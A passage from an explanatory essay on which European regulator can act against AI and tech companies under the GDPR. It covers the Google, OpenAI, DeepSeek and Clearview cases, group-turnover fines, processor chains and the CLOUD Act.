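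The CNIL had accepted that Google Ireland took part in the work but, according to JD Supra, found that only the American company had decision-making power over Android and the creation of accounts. The court agreed in June 2020. Hunton's *French Highest Administrative Court Upholds 50 Million Euro Fine against Google* gives two reasons. Nobody had shown that Google Ireland directed Google's other European companies, so it wasn't the group's European headquarters, and Google LLC alone had decided why and how to use the data. Google therefore had no lead regulator, and the CNIL could act in France. Google made its Irish company the controller for most European users within days of the fine, too late to affect the case.

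The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, adopted a strict version of this test in February 2024. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024), regulators should:

1. identify the use of data at issue;
2. identify its controller or joint controllers;
3. find the controller's establishments in the EU;
4. check whether one of them decides why and how to use the data and has the power to have those decisions carried out.

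If people outside the EU make the decisions, the controller has no main establishment there, and any national regulator can act in its own country. A regional headquarters is only a starting point for the inquiry. The controller has to prove where it makes the decisions, and regulators can challenge its evidence.

Because the controller bears the burden of proof, regulators do not have to prove from outside the company who makes the decisions. The company has a reason to produce its own records because it wants to deal with a single regulator. To have the Irish regulator as its lead, Alder would have to show that the handful of people at Alder Ireland really decided how to use Europeans' data. It would probably fail, since Alder's board makes those decisions in America.

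*European Data Protection Board Clarifies the One Stop Shop Test*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, objected that the GDPR doesn't say this. Under the GDPR's definition, the main establishment is the place of central administration in the EU, unless another EU establishment makes the decisions about data. Read literally, that definition would cover a Dublin headquarters that runs the European business, even if the company made every decision about data in California. The French court's wording in the Google case left room for that reading.

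The law firm's reading fits the law's wording better, but the EDPB relied more on the preamble and drafting history. The Commission's first draft would have allowed a main establishment even if nobody in the EU made decisions about data, and lawmakers removed that passage. The removal is good evidence of what lawmakers wanted, but the EDPB's opinion doesn't bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point. The opinion doesn't address companies with a single EU establishment. A company with one small office in Dublin might therefore get a lead regulator without passing the test, then have to pass it after opening a second office in Paris.

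By 2025 the CNIL was holding both Google companies responsible. RPC's *France's CNIL Google decision clarifies joint controllership and cookie consent* reported that the CNIL fined Google LLC €200 million and Google Ireland €125 million over advertisements in Gmail and cookies set without valid consent. These practices affected more than 74 million users in France. The lead-regulator rule didn't apply because the practices fall under a separate EU directive without such a rule.

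Unlike the Commission in the X case, the CNIL fined each company separately, so it can't collect Google LLC's €200 million from Google Ireland. CNIL (2025) recorded that Alphabet, which owns all of Google LLC, had turnover of $350 billion in 2024, but the CNIL didn't fine Alphabet. The two fines together equal about 0.1% of that turnover.

### OpenAI: an Irish company arrives partway through a case

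OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT. It opened one while the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was investigating it, and the Garante eventually lost its case as a result.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | A software error shows some users other people's data |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI reports the error to the Irish regulator |
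| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues an emergency order against OpenAI |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante makes formal accusations |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish regulator recognises OpenAI Ireland as an EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | A court in Rome annuls the decision |

The emergency order, which temporarily barred OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy, quickly led to changes. The Garante suspended the order 12 days later, subject to nine conditions. By the end of April 2023, OpenAI reported that it had published a fuller privacy notice, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and added an age check that relied on users' own answers.

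The Garante took another 18 months to fine OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT, had informed people poorly and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to report the March error to the Garante and to run an information campaign properly. The Garante addressed its decision to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the American company that offered and ran ChatGPT. OpenAI Ireland's arrival changed who could judge these breaches, but OpenAI OpCo was still the company that had committed them.

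The error that OpenAI didn't report to the Garante shows how a company can pick the wrong regulator. It let some users see the titles of other people's chats and exposed some paying customers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. OpenAI told the Irish regulator within the 72 hours the law allows and assumed that regulator would inform the others. But OpenAI Ireland didn't exist until the next day, so the Garante said OpenAI should have told the regulator of every country with affected users, including Italy, which had 440.

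By the time of the fine, the Garante accepted that the Irish regulator had become OpenAI's lead regulator, so it sent continuing breaches to Ireland and kept those that had ended before 15 February 2024. It kept the failure to report the error, for example, because it treated that breach as complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline expired. It left Ireland to decide whether OpenAI could rely on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training, because that practice continued.

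The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, rejected this division. It annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the power to make it, and didn't consider OpenAI's nine other arguments. The judge relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which allows the lead role to move to another regulator until there is a final decision. If a company creates its first EU establishment during a case, the case should move to the regulator in that country.

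The Garante had read the opinion as covering only continuing breaches, because the EDPB wrote that the questions "mainly relate" to them. The judge replied that "mainly" doesn't mean "only", and that a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. The judge added that if a regulator's power depended on whether each breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breaches before deciding whether the regulator could punish them, and several regulators could end up with parts of the same case. Other regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

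*Establish, Then Escape*, by Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, argues that the court's rule is clear but may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI's early breaches. The court explained why the Garante had lost its power, but not how the Irish regulator could have gained power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment.

The EDPB's opinion gives some support to each side. It says "every pending proceeding" moves to the new lead regulator, which can use the evidence already gathered. That suggests Ireland could have continued the Italian case. But the EDPB also described the lead regulator's power as coming from an establishment responsible for the data use at issue, and OpenAI Ireland can hardly have been responsible for an error from four days before it was incorporated. Christakis and Monga suggested a ruling from the Court of Justice, which would be the surest way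 to settle this.

The choice of cut-off date decided whether Italy kept the case. When the French and Swedish regulators asked the EDPB for its opinion, they listed several points at which a regulator's power might become fixed, including the complaint, the start of an investigation, the start of formal proceedings and the final decision. The EDPB chose the final decision. Italy would have kept the case under any of the others, though by only 20 days if the test had been the formal accusations of January 2024. The EDPB reasoned, sensibly, that a regulator with the company's office in its territory has a better chance of enforcing its decision.

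Its choice also gives companies an incentive to wait. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) described how any foreign developer could launch without an EU office, deal with any emergency orders, and then set up in the country whose regulator it prefers before anyone fines it. The EDPB tried to prevent this by requiring a real and lasting establishment. OpenAI Ireland was recognised almost 11 months after its incorporation, so a company would need to start well before it expected a fine. But a large developer will want a European office anyway, so the EDPB's requirement mainly stops companies from using just a postal address.

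The fine had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante could appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

Letting a regulator keep its jurisdiction once it has made formal accusations would remove most of a developer's incentive to move. Lawmakers could instead keep the present cut-off and say expressly that the new lead regulator can punish earlier conduct. Either would be better than leaving a gap in enforcement for the months after a launch, when a developer is probably least prepared to comply.

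### DeepSeek: a company that said it wasn't there

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when its chatbot topped the app-store charts. The Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop using the data of people in Italy.

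The GDPR covers a company with no EU office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour there. OpenAI had made a milder version of DeepSeek's argument, saying that the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT only once people in the EU had discovered the service and started using it. The Garante answered that the test was the company's intention to offer a service, and that a free, simple website open to the whole world showed that intention.

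This stretches the usual test a little, since EU courts look for signs such as advertising aimed at a country, and a website isn't an offer to Europeans just because they can open it. But DeepSeek's position looks weak because its chatbot accepts accounts from people in Italy, which goes beyond giving them a page to read.

A company in this position must normally appoint a representative in the EU. German regulators began asking about this in early 2025 because DeepSeek seemed not to have appointed one. The representative acts as a contact and, like a representative under the AI Act, doesn't normally pay the company's fines. It also doesn't count as an establishment, so it doesn't give the company a lead regulator.

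DeepSeek therefore has to deal with each country separately. In *Establish, Then Escape*, Christakis and Monga counted a dozen European regulators investigating it in parallel. Under the Rome court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened a genuine EU subsidiary a month before one of them issued a fine, every regulator outside the subsidiary's country would lose its power over the company, even though DeepSeek had claimed it wasn't in Europe.

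Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to act against DeepSeek through companies that, unlike DeepSeek, have European offices. In June 2025 the commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, on the grounds that it sent users' data to China without the protection EU law requires. Under the Digital Services Act, app stores must examine such reports but may reject them.

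Removing an app wouldn't affect DeepSeek's downloadable models. If a German hospital runs one on its own machines, the prompts stay with the hospital, which is their controller. DeepSeek remains a controller for the personal data it used in training, but has no role in processing what the hospital's doctors type.

### Clearview: fines without an office to collect from

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that it sells mainly to police forces. It has no office in the EU or Britain. Regulators in Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum thought OpenAI's penalty looked high compared with Clearview's Italian fine, since many people had criticised Clearview for mass biometric surveillance. But fines of any size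 have little effect on Clearview, because it has no European assets and doesn't pay them.

The British regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview's main defence was that it served only foreign police and security agencies, whose work lay outside British privacy law. A tribunal accepted this in 2023, but the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals, disagreed in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that a private company doesn't acquire a foreign government's exemption by selling to it. The case went back to the lower tribunal to decide the remaining issues.

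The ruling matters for other vendor chains because a supplier can fall under privacy law through how its customers use its product. But the ruling doesn't make the fine easier to collect.

Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to Clearview's managers. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said it was considering whether it could hold directors personally responsible if they knew about the breaches, could have stopped them and didn't. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A director may own property in Europe or want to travel there, even if the company has no assets there. But proving that a director knew about a breach and could have stopped it is harder than proving whose name is on a company's accounts, and this approach has not yet been shown to work. The Dutch regulator also warned that Dutch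 organisations, which it can easily reach, could face fines for using Clearview.

### Fines based on the whole group

The most serious breaches of the GDPR can bring fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Two judgments of the Court of Justice explain whose turnover counts. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), about a German property company that had kept tenants' data too long, the court held that the maximum depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", the competition-law concept that the Commission used against X. In *ILVA* (2025), about a Danish furniture chain that belonged to a larger group, the court confirmed that the group's turnover sets the maximum. It added that the group's real economic strength also affects the fine, which must still be proportionate.

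If Alder Ireland were a controller with turnover of €30 million, 4% of that would be €1.2 million, so the €20 million maximum would apply. With Alder's group turnover of $4 billion, the maximum becomes $160 million. Using group turnover prevents a group from limiting its fines by giving responsibility for data to a small subsidiary. But the two judgments concern only the size of the fine and don't make the parent pay it.

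In *Deutsche Wohnen* the court also held that a regulator can fine a company without identifying the employee or manager at fault, but must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. PPC Land reported that a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in March 2026 because the regulator had not assessed negligence, although the court confirmed that Amazon had broken the GDPR. A regulator must therefore examine the company's fault even if it has chosen the right company and used its group's turnover.

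### Knowing every processor

A controller remains responsible when its processor hires another processor, which may hire a third. In October 2024 the EDPB advised that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain readily available. They should also be able to show that each processor offers enough protection for the data, and should check more thoroughly where the risk is higher.

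Suppose a clinic buys software that summarises patients' notes. The software company sends the notes to a reseller of AI services, which uses a model on a cloud platform, and the cloud company hires a contractor for technical support. If the contractor can see the notes, the clinic should be able to name all four companies. This rule depends on who handles personal data, unlike DORA's rule on subcontractors, so it applies even if the clinic could keep working without the software.

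A list of processors can omit the company that made the model. If the clinic's notes go to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic normally doesn't receive them, so it isn't a processor of the notes even though it trained the model that summarises them. The list also omits anyone who only owns the building or the chips. It is useful for finding out who could leak a patient's notes, but it may not identify the company that could correct a dangerous summary.

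### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

When data is stored in a cloud region, which government can order the cloud company to hand it over may matter more than who the controller and lead regulator are. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer suspected of drug trafficking. The emails were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant couldn't reach data in Ireland, while the government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

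A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, in a ruling that made the outcome depend on where the emails were stored. Microsoft generally chose the data centre according to the country users named when they signed up, and didn't check their answers. An American suspect could therefore have put emails out of reach by claiming to live in Ireland.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had decided the government's appeal in the Microsoft case. Under the Act, a provider under American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case because nothing remained to decide.

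An American warrant could therefore reach Alder's prompts in the German cloud region if the cloud company were American. The same would probably be true of a developer's weights if it kept a copy in a European cloud account. A customer that limits cross-region routing decides where its requests run, but not which governments can demand the stored copies. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order isn't a sufficient reason to transfer personal data unless an international agreement supports it, so a cloud company could face an American order to hand over a file and a European fine for doing so.

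Control is a better test than location for an investigator, because a company can't defeat it by moving a file, but it is harder to apply. An American parent whose engineers can log in to its German subsidiary's systems probably controls the data there. If an independent German company operates the service and holds the only keys, the American company may have nothing to produce, or only encrypted files. A customer can get some of the same protection by encrypting its data and keeping the key. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process a prompt unencrypted to answer it.
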